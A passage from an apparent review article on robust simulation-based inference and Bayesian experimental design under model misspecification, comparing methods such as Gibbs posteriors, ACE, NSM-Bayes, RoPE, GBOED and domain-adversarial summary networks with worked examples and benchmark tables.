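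But a lower learning rate discounts the nine good readings as much as the bad one. A better remedy for an outlier is to cap each reading's loss. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from θ, as under normal noise, up to a distance of 3, and stays at 4.5 beyond that.

| Update for nine readings of 0 and one of 60 | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem (ω = 1) | 5.45 | 0.30 |
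| Power posterior, ω = 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Power posterior, ω = 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Capped loss, ω = 1 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Without the cap, the total loss is 1,800 at θ = 0 and 1,620 at θ = 6, so the data favour 6. With the cap, the totals are 4.5 and 45, so the data favour 0. The stuck reading adds the same 4.5 at every θ below 57, and this constant cancels when the posterior is normalised, which leaves the posterior from the nine good readings. The power posterior gets close to 0 only when ω is so low that the data barely change the prior.

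The loss also determines the estimation target. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) defines the target under a wrong model as the parameter value that minimizes a chosen discrepancy between the model and the true distribution. For the sensor that sticks one time in ten, the capped loss moves the target from the pseudo-true value of 6 to 0, the value the sensor was supposed to measure.

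A loss has no natural scale, so someone must choose its weight ω. Doubling ω in the capped example would shrink the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.23 without any new data. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) set ω by resampling the observed readings many times. They adjust it until about 95% of the 95% regions from the resampled datasets contain the parameter that best fits the original readings.

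### Amortizing the loss

For most simulators, even the loss takes a lot of computation. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Scientific Simulators via Amortized Cost Estimation* (Gao, Deistler and Macke, 2023) defines this loss, or cost, as the average distance between the observed data and data simulated with a given parameter value. Without a network to estimate it, MCMC would need new simulations for every value it visits.

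Their method, amortized cost estimation (ACE), trains a network to predict this cost. Each training example has a parameter value θ, a dataset x simulated from it, and a separate target dataset. The network receives only θ and the target, and is trained to predict the distance between x and the target. Because x is not an input, the network's best prediction is the average distance over datasets simulated from θ, which is the cost. The targets include other simulations, simulations with added noise, and any real datasets already available, so that the network also learns costs for data the simulator can't reproduce.

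At deployment, ACE uses the network's predicted costs to sample from the Gibbs posterior with MCMC. This requires no further simulations, and the user can change ω without retraining, but each dataset still needs its own MCMC run.

Gao and colleagues tested ACE on recordings from ten real neurons, each of which fired at least 12 times. They fitted a standard neuron model with eight parameters, then simulated new recordings from the posteriors. Only 35.6% of the recordings simulated from NPE's posterior had more than five spikes, compared with 66%, 87% and 96% for ACE at learning rates of 25, 50 and 100. With ten times as many training simulations, NPE improved but still matched the real recordings less well than ACE at the two higher rates.

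This shows that ACE finds parameters whose simulations resemble the data, which is its stated aim. The true parameters of these neurons are unknown, so the test can't show whether ACE recovered them.

To be robust, ACE also needs a distance that limits the influence of extreme readings, such as MMD with a bounded kernel. With squared distance, the sensor's cost is still lowest at θ = 6.

Bharti and colleagues developed a successor with a proof of robustness, neural score-matching Bayes (NSM-Bayes). It first learns the likelihood with a network, as NLE does. Its loss then compares the slope of the model's log-density with that of the real data, and gives each reading x a weight:

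w(x) = ( 1 + (x − m)² / s² )^(−1/ζ)

Here m and s are estimates of the centre and spread that outliers barely affect, and ζ controls how fast the weight falls. If m is 0, s is 1 and ζ is 1, the reading of 60 gets a weight of 1/3,601. The loss uses the square of the weight, about 1 in 13 million. Suppose the learning rate is set so that the method would reproduce Bayes' theorem if all weights were equal. The posterior is then centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32, as with the capped loss.

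Bharti and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the network and the prior, a tiny amount of contamination has a bounded effect on the NSM-Bayes posterior, however extreme the contaminating value. They also prove that no such bound holds for NLE.

Each of the main benchmark's 20 runs drew 100 readings from a distribution with four unknown parameters and shifted about 10% of them down by 50. NPE-RS, shown in the table, trains its summary network to produce similar summaries for real and simulated data.

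| Method | Mean squared error | 95% regions that contained the truth | Inference time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLE | 15.0 | 0% | 36 |
| NPE-RS | 8.0 | 15% | 41 |
| ACE | 4.6 | 85% | 390 |
| NSM-Bayes | 5.5 | 100% | 163 |
| NSM-Bayes, fast version | 6.1 | 100% | 5 |

The fast version restricts the form of the network and requires a normal prior. The posterior then has a formula, so there is no need for MCMC, and most of the five seconds go into choosing ω. Neither version had the lowest error. A robust variant of NLE did, at 3.8, but it understated its uncertainty so much that its 95% regions never contained the truth, which can make even a fairly close estimate dangerous.

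NSM-Bayes also did well when 5% of 100 simulated epidemics had half their cases missing, and when 10% of 100 radio measurements contained only noise. In the epidemic test, ACE's posterior missed the true parameters.

All these cases have many independent readings, most of them good. If seven of the ten sensor readings were stuck at 5, the capped loss would discount the three good ones and put the posterior around 4.4. Bharti and colleagues add that their method does not suit discrete data or likelihoods with widely separated peaks, and that they studied only outliers. If a simulator is slightly wrong about every reading, there are no distinct bad readings for the weights to discount.

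### Learning the gap from real cases with known parameters

Sometimes researchers can measure the parameter directly in a few cases but must infer it from more easily collected data in the rest. A hospital might measure how much blood the heart pumps per beat in a small group of patients, then estimate it for others from their pulse waveforms. Researchers can use the measured cases to learn how reality differs from the simulator, instead of guessing an error model.

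Wehenkel and colleagues use real measurements with known parameter values in robust posterior estimation (RoPE). They first train an ordinary NPE network on simulations. For each measurement, they run the simulator at the known parameter value and average the resulting summaries. They then fine-tune a copy of the summary network until its summary of the real measurement is close to that average.

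Next they take a batch of real datasets whose parameters are unknown and match it to a batch of simulated ones. They use optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total cost. The cost here is the squared distance between summaries. A real dataset can match several simulations, and its posterior is a weighted average of theirs:

p(θ | real dataset i) = Σ α_ij q(θ | simulated dataset j)

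The weights α_ij come from the matching, so the part of the network that computes the posterior receives only simulated data and does not have to extrapolate. The setting γ controls how widely the matching spreads these weights. When γ is large, every real dataset matches all simulations about equally, and the posterior returns to the prior.

Wehenkel and colleagues ran six tests of 2,000 cases each. Four used artificial faults, such as leaving friction out of a pendulum simulator. The other two used real equipment with known settings. In a light tunnel, the network inferred a lamp's colour and the dimming effect of polarizing filters from camera images. In a wind tunnel, it inferred the position of a hatch from air-pressure curves. RoPE was the only method whose posteriors were consistently calibrated or slightly underconfident while being much more informative than the prior, even with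 the smallest sets of labelled cases.

The number of labelled cases RoPE needs depends on the problem. In the tumour, blood-flow and wind-tunnel tests, matching without fine-tuning worked about as well as RoPE, so the labelled cases added little. They helped considerably in the pendulum and light-tunnel tests. With more labelled cases, a plain network trained only on them generally matched or overtook RoPE, although the network tended to be overconfident. In the light-tunnel test, RoPE was still ahead with more than 1,000 labelled cases. Fine-tuning without matching gave poor results in every test except the epidemic one.

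In a later comparison, however, RoPE did worse than plain NPE. *MA-SBI* (2026), which presents a method that uses text descriptions in place of labelled cases, tested RoPE on a standard synthetic problem with 500 labelled cases. A classifier could tell RoPE's posterior samples from the correct ones about 90% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. Increasing the batch of real datasets from 12 to 200 lowered this only to about 86%. No public code for RoPE existed, so the experiment used a reimplementation, and differences from the original may explain part of the poor result.

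RoPE needs a batch, which rules out problems where cases arrive one at a time. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out this limit and proposes a correction that also drops one of RoPE's main assumptions, that a real dataset contains no information about θ beyond what the matching simulated data contain. Because of this assumption, RoPE cannot use an informative effect that the simulator leaves out entirely.

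Wehenkel and colleagues also expect matching to become harder as the number of parameters grows. In particle physics, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that a related use of optimal transport, which corrects the simulator with control data, scales well to high dimensions for one important class of models.

The matching also relies on the prior. Suppose every real reading is 2 units higher than the simulations. The sensor might be adding 2, or the true values might be 2 higher than the prior suggests. In its standard form, RoPE must use all simulations equally, so it matches the lowest real readings to the lowest simulated ones and removes the difference. This corrects a sensor error, but if the prior is wrong, it removes a real difference in the true values. In the earlier clinic example, it would force the average probability of bacterial infection to about 30%, even in a hospital where the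 true share is 60%.

RoPE\*, a looser version of RoPE, can leave some simulations unused. It gave better posteriors in the pendulum and light-tunnel tests with a wrong prior, and in the pendulum test the best setting became looser as the prior became worse. The user must still decide how far to trust the prior.

### When the error model is wrong or the discarded data were right

Critics object that an error model is one more assumption about a process that nobody understands. Elsemüller and colleagues, for example, say that NNPE "requires strong assumptions" about how the misspecification arises. The choice of error model also affects the posterior. In one example in *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025), a spike-and-slab model gave a more concentrated posterior than a model based on the Laplace distribution, which is also heavy-tailed.

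Ward and colleagues can reply that ordinary NPE also has an error model, in which the error is always zero. Their error model was wrong in all four tasks and still improved most of the estimates, which is a good reason to prefer a rough error model to none when one expects faults. The resulting uncertainty may still be unreliable, because the real errors may differ in size from those the model assumes, or be less independent of one another.

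*Misspecification-robust amortised simulation-based inference using variational methods* also proposes learning the error model from the real data instead of choosing its settings by hand. But unless the true parameters are known, one often can't tell from the data alone whether a difference from the simulations is an error or a real change in θ.

A more serious objection is that the discounted data may be correct. Elsemüller and colleagues argue that ignoring data in conflict with the model leaves less information to correct a poor prior. When the working sensor measures a true value of 6, the mean and median of its readings are both near 6, which is extremely improbable under the prior. With the settings used by Ward and colleagues, RNPE assigns about 98% probability to both summaries being wrong. Its posterior is centred near 1 and is almost as wide as the prior, whereas the assumed model's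 exact posterior is centred at 5.45, close to the true value.

The capped loss avoids this mistake here because it compares the readings with every candidate value of θ, including values the prior makes unlikely. If all ten readings are 6, rejecting them gives a loss of 45. Accepting them gives a loss of about 16, nearly all of it a penalty from the prior, so the posterior stays around 5.45. With only two readings of 6, accepting them would give a loss of 12 and rejecting them 9, so they would have little effect on the posterior.

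RNPE's diagnosis can help in such cases. When the sensor sticks, it flags the mean but is inconclusive about the median, whereas a wrong prior leads it to flag both, even though the mean and median agree. A scientist who notices that agreement has reason to question the prior before discarding the data.

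## Choosing experiments that tolerate a wrong model

A robust posterior is still limited by the data collected. In the straight-line example, measuring only at x = 1 made it impossible to tell the slope from the curvature, even with the correct model. A capped loss doesn't help, because the readings agree with one another and there are no outliers to discount.

The main argument for building robustness into the choice of experiments is that a better analysis can't replace data nobody collected. If researchers find a better model later, they can quickly refit the old data, but they can't go back and draw a patient's blood at a time they didn't sample. A trained design policy makes this problem worse because it repeats the same mistake in every experiment it runs.

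### Replacing the likelihood in the design objective

Expected information gain (EIG) uses the assumed likelihood to compute the posterior after each possible outcome, and again to decide how much each outcome counts in the average. Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood with a loss in both places. They call the method generalised Bayesian optimal experimental design (GBOED), and its score for an experiment is the Gibbs EIG:

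GEIG(ξ) = ∫ KL[ p_G(θ | ξ, y) ‖ p(θ) ] w(y | ξ) dy

Here p_G is the Gibbs posterior, and the weight of an outcome is

w(y | ξ) = m(y | ξ) / ∫ m(y′ | ξ) dy′, with m(y | ξ) = ∫ p(θ) exp( −ω ℓ(θ; ξ, y) ) dθ

An outcome gets more weight if parameter values that are likely under the prior fit it with a small loss. The weights sum to one, but they express how much the experimenter would trust each outcome, not how likely it is to occur.

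In the clinic, suppose the doctor keeps the likelihood but lowers the learning rate ω to 0.5, which replaces each probability in the likelihood with its square root. A positive test then raises the chance of a bacterial infection from 30% to 48%, instead of the 66% given by Bayes' theorem, and a negative test lowers it to 13% instead of 5%. The weight of a positive result rises from 41% to 45%, and the test's Gibbs EIG is 0.07 nats, compared with an EIG of 0.23. The lower score affects the doctor's choice only if it changes the ranking of experiments. This can happen because a loss doesn't shrink every experiment's score by the same factor.

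For most models, the Gibbs EIG has no formula. Barlas and colleagues estimate it by drawing 10,000 pairs of parameters and outcomes from the assumed model and computing, for each pair, the logarithm of the Gibbs posterior density divided by the prior density. The pairs occur with the frequencies of the likelihood rather than the loss, so each one gets an importance weight proportional to

exp( −ω ℓ(θ; ξ, y) ) / p(y | θ, ξ)

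In the clinic, a simulated bacterial patient with a negative test gets a weight of 3.2, and one with a positive test gets 1.05. If ω is 1 and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, all weights are equal and the result is the usual estimate of EIG. The further the loss is from the likelihood, the more a few pairs dominate the estimate. In a linear regression test with a power likelihood, the effective sample size was 97% of the 10,000 pairs at ω = 0.8 and 32% at ω = 0.4.

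Strictly, the Gibbs EIG has no definite value for a loss that limits the effect of outliers, unless someone restricts the range of possible outcomes. The capped loss in the stuck-sensor example never exceeds 4.5, so an outcome of a million has the same small m as an outcome of a thousand, and the integral of m over all outcomes is infinite. Barlas and colleagues assume that this integral is finite, but their preferred loss, a weighted score-matching loss much like the one in NSM-Bayes, also levels off for extreme outcomes when the noise is normal. Their estimates stay finite because they simulate outcomes from the assumed model, which rarely produces such extreme values.

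### How much the designs contributed in four tests

Barlas and colleagues compared GBOED with ordinary Bayesian design on four problems, and chose each experiment after seeing the previous outcome.

- In linear regression, each method took ten readings. The true lines, such as y = 10 − 7x, have coefficients far from what the standard normal priors expect.
- In pharmacokinetics, it chose when to take one blood sample from each of five patients, to learn how fast the body absorbs and eliminates a drug.
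- The other two were versions of the tasks on which Barlas and Salako tested trained policies: learning a person's preferences from ten answers, and locating two hidden sources from 30 measurements.

In the outlier scenario, a random amount was subtracted from 30% to 50% of the outcomes. In the wrong-noise scenario, the real noise had a different shape or a larger spread than the model assumed. The table gives the error in the final predictions, measured as root mean squared error (RMSE) for preferences and as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the true, outlier-free outcomes for the other problems.

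| Problem and data | EIG designs, Bayesian posterior | EIG designs, Gibbs posterior | Random designs, Gibbs posterior | GBOED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct noise | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| Regression, outliers | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Regression, wrong noise | 0.162 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.113 |
| Drug, correct model | 0.111 | 0.372 | 0.432 | 0.348 |
| Drug, outliers | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.424 | 0.367 |
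| Drug, wrong noise | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.204 |
| Preferences, correct model | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.139 |
| Preferences, outliers | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Preferences, wrong noise | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.322 |
| Sources, correct model | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Sources, outliers | 0.124 | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Sources, wrong noise | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

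With outliers, GBOED beat ordinary design on all four problems. In three of them, most of the improvement (72% to 86%) came from switching to the Gibbs posterior while still choosing experiments by EIG. In the preference problem, that switch gave only 30% of the improvement, and random designs did almost as well as GBOED. In a four-dimensional version of location finding, the advantage of the Gibbs EIG over EIG nearly disappeared, with errors of 0.018 and 0.019.

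A further test supports this. Barlas and colleagues used their preferred loss to reanalyse regression data that contained outliers and had been collected by ordinary Bayesian design. The error was 0.503, against 0.480 when GBOED also chose the data, a difference smaller than either standard error (both above 0.03). With an unweighted version of the loss, the data from Bayesian design gave slightly better predictions than the data from GBOED (0.512 against 0.519). Regression is a weak test of design, though, because most of the methods led to measurements at the ends of the range.

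In the drug problem, GBOED's robustness made it less accurate when the model was correct, with an error three times that of ordinary design. Barlas and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, since they had set the learning rate to 0.2 and had only five blood samples to learn from.

In regression, GBOED did best even when the noise model was correct, but probably not because of its robustness. At a learning rate of 1, its loss gives a fully weighted reading 1.4 to 3.1 times the influence it has under Bayes' theorem, depending on the noise level. This helps the posterior move away from a bad prior. The unweighted loss, which has no protection against outliers, did nearly as well, at 0.081.

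### Designing against the worst nearby process

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) object that GBOED introduces the Gibbs posterior ad hoc, and they instead derive a robust objective from a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, or a probability distribution over experiments. An imaginary opponent, called nature, then picks the joint distribution q of parameters and outcomes that makes the choice least informative.

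With no limits, nature would make the outcomes independent of the parameters, and every experiment would be worthless. The distribution q must therefore stay within a Kullback–Leibler distance ρ of the assumed model, averaged over the experiments that might be run:

E over ξ of KL[ q(θ, y | ξ) ‖ p(θ, y | ξ) ] ≤ ρ

The distributions that meet this condition form the ambiguity set. They can differ from the assumed model in the prior, the likelihood or both. The experimenter's utility is KL[ q(θ, y | ξ) ‖ p(θ) q(y | ξ) ]. This is the information that someone who knew q would gain relative to the original prior.

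To solve the game, Abdulsamad and colleagues replace the limit ρ with a price β that nature pays for each nat of distance. For any single experiment, nature's best choice then has an exact solution, and the value of the game is a quantity known as Sibson's α-mutual information, with α = β / (1 + β):

I_α(ξ) = α/(α − 1) · log ∫ [ ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ, ξ)^α dθ ]^(1/α) dy

As α approaches 1, nature loses its freedom and I_α becomes the ordinary EIG. As α approaches 0, I_α falls to zero for every experiment. The solution also shows that the experimenter should update with the power posterior at learning rate α.

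For the clinic with α = 0.5, and therefore a price of 1, the inner integral is 0.3√0.9 + 0.7√0.2 = 0.598 for a positive test and 0.721 for a negative one. Their squares add up to 0.877, so I_α = −log 0.877 = 0.131 nats.

In the worst case, the test detects 71% of bacterial infections instead of 90% and gives a false positive in 29% of viral cases instead of 20%, and bacterial infections make up 27% of cases instead of 30%. This process is 0.057 nats from the assumed model, and the test yields 0.074 nats of information under it. Adding the two gives the 0.131.

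A second case shows how α changes the choice of experiments. Suppose someone can take two readings of unknown quantities A and B. Each reading has a noise standard deviation of 1, and the priors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 for A and 1 for B.

| Readings | Ordinary EIG (α = 1) | I_α at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of A, one of B | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Two of A | 1.10 | 0.80 |

With normal noise in a linear model, halving α has the same effect as doubling the noise variance. One reading of A then leaves so much uncertainty that a second reading of A is worth more than a first reading of B. Abdulsamad and colleagues also show that, for α near 1, I_α is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for how much the information gain varies, so experiments that are very informative only with luck score lower.

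Go and Isaac (2022) had already used an ambiguity set in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*. Abdulsamad and colleagues explain that this method guards only against a wrong prior. In the clinic example, the ambiguity set would allow for a different share of bacterial infections but not for different test error rates.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested their objective on two problems with exact formulas, running 10,000 simulated experiments for each. One was linear regression in which the noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. The other was an A/B test that split 100 people between two versions and counted the responses to each. Those counts varied more than the model allowed.

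In regression, lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the error under optimal designs only from 0.257 to 0.247. Under random designs, the same change reduced the error from 0.682 to 0.462, a gain that can only come from the posterior. In the A/B test, lowering α to 0.115 reduced the error under optimal designs by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. The ordinary posterior was badly overconfident, and credible regions contained the true parameters more often at lower α.

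The design behind the A/B result makes it look less attractive. In a closer comparison, the optimal design gave all 100 people version B at every α tested from 0.011 to 0.147. The average error of the two estimated rates went down, probably because the prior for A was already informative. But the experiment provided no information about A, even though the purpose of an A/B test is to compare the two versions.

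In that comparison, the Gibbs EIG assigned 30 to 39 people to version A at the same values of α, with slightly higher errors. This early form did not normalize the weights to add up to one. Abdulsamad and colleagues note that with normalization and a power likelihood as the loss, the two objectives are the same in linear regression.

The maximin approach cannot protect against an outcome that has zero probability under the assumed model. In the hearing test, pressing the button for an inaudible tone is such an outcome. Any process that includes these mistakes is infinitely far from the model, so no finite radius covers it. Probabilities of 0 and 1 also stay the same when raised to the power α. The robust design would therefore play the same tones as before and settle on the same false interval. It can help only after the experimenter gives mistakes a small probability in the model.

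The tie that allowed the bad design in the straight-line example also remains, because ten readings at x = 1 and five at each end both score ½ log(1 + 1000α) for every α. The same holds for GBOED with a power likelihood. Both methods treat the readings as noisier than the model assumes, and assuming extra noise gives no reason to check whether the relationship is linear.

### Measuring where predictions will matter

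R-IDeA, the rule that Tang and colleagues derive from their analysis of prediction error, is aimed at this kind of fault. It scores a candidate experiment on three properties:

- Informativeness is the usual expected information gain.
- Representativeness measures how closely the collected data match a reference set of points where the predictions will be used. After several readings at x = 1, a reading at −1 or in the middle of the range improves the match. This breaks the tie in the straight-line example, and it gives some value to a reading at x = 0, whose EIG is zero.
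- De-amplification favours points where the error from having limited data should oppose the error built into the model.

De-amplification is the least reliable of these terms, because the true function is unknown and the method has to estimate the term with a model that may itself be wrong. Still, Tang and colleagues found that the full rule gave better predictions than rules based on informativeness, representativeness or both, which suggests that the de-amplification term helps.

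Barlas and colleagues included R-IDeA in three of their four tests, with mixed results. In regression, it matched ordinary design when the noise matched the model, but with outliers its error was 0.721, compared with 0.548 for ordinary design. They suggest that R-IDeA may retain information from outliers because it uses a separate set of real data to choose the next experiment. In location finding, its error was 0.094 with the correct model, where ordinary design had almost none. They think this is probably because R-IDeA must choose from a finite list of candidate points. With outliers, its error rose only to 0.101, which is better than ordinary design but worse than GBOED.

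In the drug problem with outliers, R-IDeA had the lowest RMSE of any method, at 1.53, compared with 1.92 for ordinary design and 3.03 for GBOED. But it also had the highest MMD, at 1.35, compared with 0.52 for ordinary design and 0.37 for GBOED. This pattern would normally mean that the predictions were well centred but far too confident.

However, these scores may not be comparable. R-IDeA's reported RMSE with the correct model is 0.24, but the noise in the true outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.32, so no prediction could score that well against noisy outcomes. The code probably scored R-IDeA's predictions against outcomes without noise.

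The tests also suited GBOED better than R-IDeA. They changed the noise or added outliers, but they never included a model with the wrong curve shape, which is the error that representative data protect against. R-IDeA was a poor defence against outliers in some problems. The tests did not examine whether GBOED with a robust loss copes when the true relationship is a curve and the model assumes a straight line.

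### Simulating with one model and fitting another

Overstall and McGree (2022) take a more direct approach in *Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Design of Experiments under an Alternative Model*. They simulate the experiment's possible outcomes with a model that may be closer to reality than the one the experimenter will fit.

Suppose the imagined outcomes in the straight-line example come from y = θx + 0.5x², and the scientist will fit y = θx. One can score a design by the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the true θ. With five readings at each end, the posterior is centred on the true slope and the average score is 3.45 nats. With all ten readings at x = 1, the posterior is centred 0.5 too high with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the average score is about −121 nats. Both designs have an EIG of 3.45 nats. The negative score means the second experiment would mislead the scientist,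 and neither GBOED with a power likelihood nor the maximin objective can detect this.

The drawback is that someone must already suspect the curve. A scientist who can write down the better model may still fit the simple one, because its parameters are the ones with a scientific meaning or because ten readings are too few to fit the richer model. A rough idea of how the simple model is wrong is often enough to choose a design. In this example, any curvature favours measuring at both ends.

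Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2026) combine Gibbs posteriors with a separate model for simulating data, which they call the designer distribution. Barlas and colleagues object that experimenters often have no model they know to be close to the truth. To compare the two approaches, they used the assumed model itself as the designer distribution, which amounts to GBOED without its importance weights. In regression, leaving out the weights raised the error from 0.077 to 0.097 with the correct noise, and from 0.480 to 0.489 with outliers. This comparison tests the weights but not the use of a separate model, because the designer distribution was identical to the assumed model.

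### Choosing the settings before any data exist

All these methods have a setting for how wrong the model might be, which the experimenter must choose before seeing any data. Abdulsamad and colleagues regard their setting, α, as a subjective choice, like the prior. Looking at the worst-case process can make that choice more concrete. For example, a doctor with no intuition about α = 0.5 can still judge whether a test advertised as detecting 90% of infections might really detect 71%.

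The radius of the ambiguity set is harder to choose when the fault is large but simple. In the straight-line example, the curve shifts the outcome at x = 1 by five times the noise, which puts the shifted process 12.5 nats from the assumed model. A set with that radius also contains far more damaging processes, so the guaranteed information from one reading falls from 2.31 nats to 0.31, even though the shift alone would not make the readings any noisier.

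For GBOED, Barlas and colleagues recommend a high learning rate if the prior may be poor, and a lower one if the prior is good but the data may not be. An experimenter may not know which applies. Barlas and colleagues chose 0.2 for the drug problem because they knew that half the readings were likely to be outliers. With the same loss and a rate of 0.8, GBOED could perform worse than the other methods when the model was wrong. In regression, it performed worse than ordinary design when the rate was 0.4 instead of 1.

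The loss has settings of its own. GBOED's preferred loss gives less weight to readings far from the current prediction, and a scale c determines how far is too far. Laplante and colleagues (2025) set c to the spread of the current predictions. In regression, that rule produced an error of 0.94 even with the correct noise, seven times that of ordinary design. The spread shrank before the method had found the line, so it discounted good readings as outliers. Barlas and colleagues instead reduce c on a fixed schedule:

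c(i) = q₁ exp( −b (i − 1) ) + q₂

where i is the number of the experiment. This lets the early readings correct a bad prior, but it leaves three constants to choose in advance.

A sensible way to choose any of these settings is to simulate data with several plausible faults, run the whole procedure at different settings, and keep one that does tolerably well on all of them. This has the main advantage of two-model design without relying on a single alternative model. The obstacle is computing time, since one simulated location-finding experiment took about 14 hours with GBOED and about 12 with ordinary design, mostly because of the long MCMC runs between measurements.

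### Training a design policy on a robust objective

In the tests by Barlas and colleagues, GBOED searches for a new design after every outcome. They suggest amortization, as in Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), to reduce this computation, but they did not train an amortized policy.

Abdulsamad and colleagues optimize what they call a "policy", a probability distribution over designs for a single round that does not take earlier outcomes as input. It is meant to handle noisy estimates of I_α. Choosing the design with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high by chance, so they give each design a probability proportional to exp(λ Î_α), where Î_α is the estimate and λ sets how far to trust it. In a ten-dimensional regression problem, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best possible design from 0.282 to 0.018. They leave planning over a sequence of experiments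 to future work.

The Gibbs EIG with a power likelihood is a robust objective that would be easy to use with existing training methods. If the noise is normal with constant variance σ², this objective equals the ordinary EIG of a model with noise variance σ²/ω, where ω is the power applied to the likelihood. DAD could therefore optimize it by training on a noisier simulator.

The location-finding results suggest that GBOED may bring only modest benefits. In the wrong-noise scenario, the true noise standard deviation was 0.8, and using ω = 0.4 is equivalent to raising the assumed value from 0.5 to 0.79. GBOED with a power likelihood therefore chose its experiments with almost exactly the right noise level, yet its error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for ordinary design. Sloman and colleagues also found earlier that assuming more noise hardly improved the designs.

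Losses that target outliers are harder to train on because the importance weights multiply over a sequence of experiments. In regression, the loss that Barlas and colleagues preferred kept an effective sample size of about 84% for each reading. If the readings were independent, a history of 30 would keep about 0.5%, so a million simulated histories would have an effective sample size of about 5,000. Training would also fix ω in the policy's network parameters, unless the network took ω as an input, as the power-posterior network of Sun and colleagues does.

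## Which posterior a robust method should return

When nine sensor readings are 0 and one is 60, self-consistency training pushes a network's answer towards 5.45, while a capped loss gives 0. Better networks and more simulations would not make these answers agree, because the two methods target different posteriors.

### Three targets

Elsemüller and colleagues sort robust methods by the posterior they aim at. Elsemüller's doctoral thesis, *AI for Cognitive Science* (2025), reprints the manuscript that they submitted to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published the study the same year. In that manuscript, they distinguish three targets:

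- The assumed model's posterior on the observed data, p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ). MCMC, plain neural posterior estimation (NPE) and self-consistency training aim at this.
- The assumed model's posterior on adjusted data x̃, p(θ | x̃) ∝ p(x̃ | θ) p(θ). Robust NPE, noisy NPE (NNPE) and RoPE aim at this. So in effect do Gibbs posteriors, because their loss acts as an adjusted likelihood.
- A posterior under an adjusted prior p̃, p̃(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p̃(θ). The thesis gives one example, a method by Wang and colleagues (2024) that first runs approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) and removes the parameter values whose simulations fit the data worst.

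In the stuck-sensor example, the assumed model's posterior is centred at 5.45. Dropping the reading of 60 moves the centre to 0, and widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 moves it to 5.99. If the sensor works and the true value is 6, the wider prior gives the best of the three answers.

Few methods adjust the prior, and Elsemüller and colleagues note that it is hard to say what the adjusted prior should be. Removing values that fit badly, as Wang and colleagues do, can't help if the original prior excluded the true value.

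Tomaselli and colleagues construct confidence sets for the parameter value that brings the model closest to reality, a target not on this list. These sets remain valid when the model is wrong, but only for that closest value, so they can still exclude the quantity the scientist wanted to measure.

### Making real and simulated summaries look alike

One group of methods adjusts the data without an explicit error model. These methods use ideas from unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled examples of one kind and must work on unlabelled examples of another. Here the labelled examples are simulations, with their parameters as labels, and the unlabelled examples are the real data.

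An early version came from Daolang Huang, who later led the work on the decision-making network TNDP. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, start from the observation that a wrong model can still reproduce some features of the data. A normal distribution fitted to skewed data can't match the skewness, but it can match the mean and the variance. They therefore train the summary network to prefer features that the model can reproduce, by adding a penalty to the NPE loss:

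L = E[ −log q(θ | h(x)) ] + λ · d( h(x), h(x_obs) )

Here h is the summary network, x is simulated data, x_obs is real data, and d measures the distance between their summaries. The penalty needs no parameter values for the real data. The weight λ sets how much alignment matters relative to accuracy on simulations.

Huang and colleagues first used the average distance between each simulated summary and the real one. This made the posteriors too wide even when the model was correct, because a few distant simulations dominated the average. They then switched to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which limits the influence of these outliers. The MMD term that Schmitt and colleagues add to the loss uses no real data, so a mismatch between the simulations and reality can still be detected, whereas alignment is meant to remove it.

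The method of Huang and colleagues aligns the simulations with a single real dataset, so it needs a new network for each one. Elsemüller and colleagues align them with many real datasets and then apply the network to others. They call this version NPE-MMD and compare it with a new method, NPE-DANN, which is based on domain-adversarial neural networks. NPE-DANN replaces the distance with a second network that tries to tell real summaries from simulated ones. Each training step works as follows:

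1. The summary network compresses a batch of simulated datasets and a batch of real ones.
2. The posterior network's loss, L_NPE, is computed on the simulated datasets.
3. The second network, called the domain classifier, estimates the probability that each summary came from a simulation. Its loss, L_D, is small when these estimates are right.
4. The classifier's weights change so as to reduce L_D, while the summary network's weights change so as to reduce L_NPE and increase L_D.

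The opposite directions in the last step come from a gradient reversal layer between the summary network and the classifier. It passes the summaries forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. With a step size of η, the summary network's weights w therefore change as follows:

w ← w − η ( ∂L_NPE/∂w − λ ∂L_D/∂w )

The reversal makes the summaries harder to tell apart until, ideally, the classifier can only guess. Without it, the second minus sign would be a plus, and the summary network would help the classifier. One update trains all three networks, but this kind of adversarial training can be unstable.

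Astronomers have begun to use both approaches. *Robust M_h using HaloFlow with Domain Adaptation* (Garuda, Lee and colleagues) uses them to estimate the masses of the halos around galaxies.

### Better with bad data, worse with a bad prior

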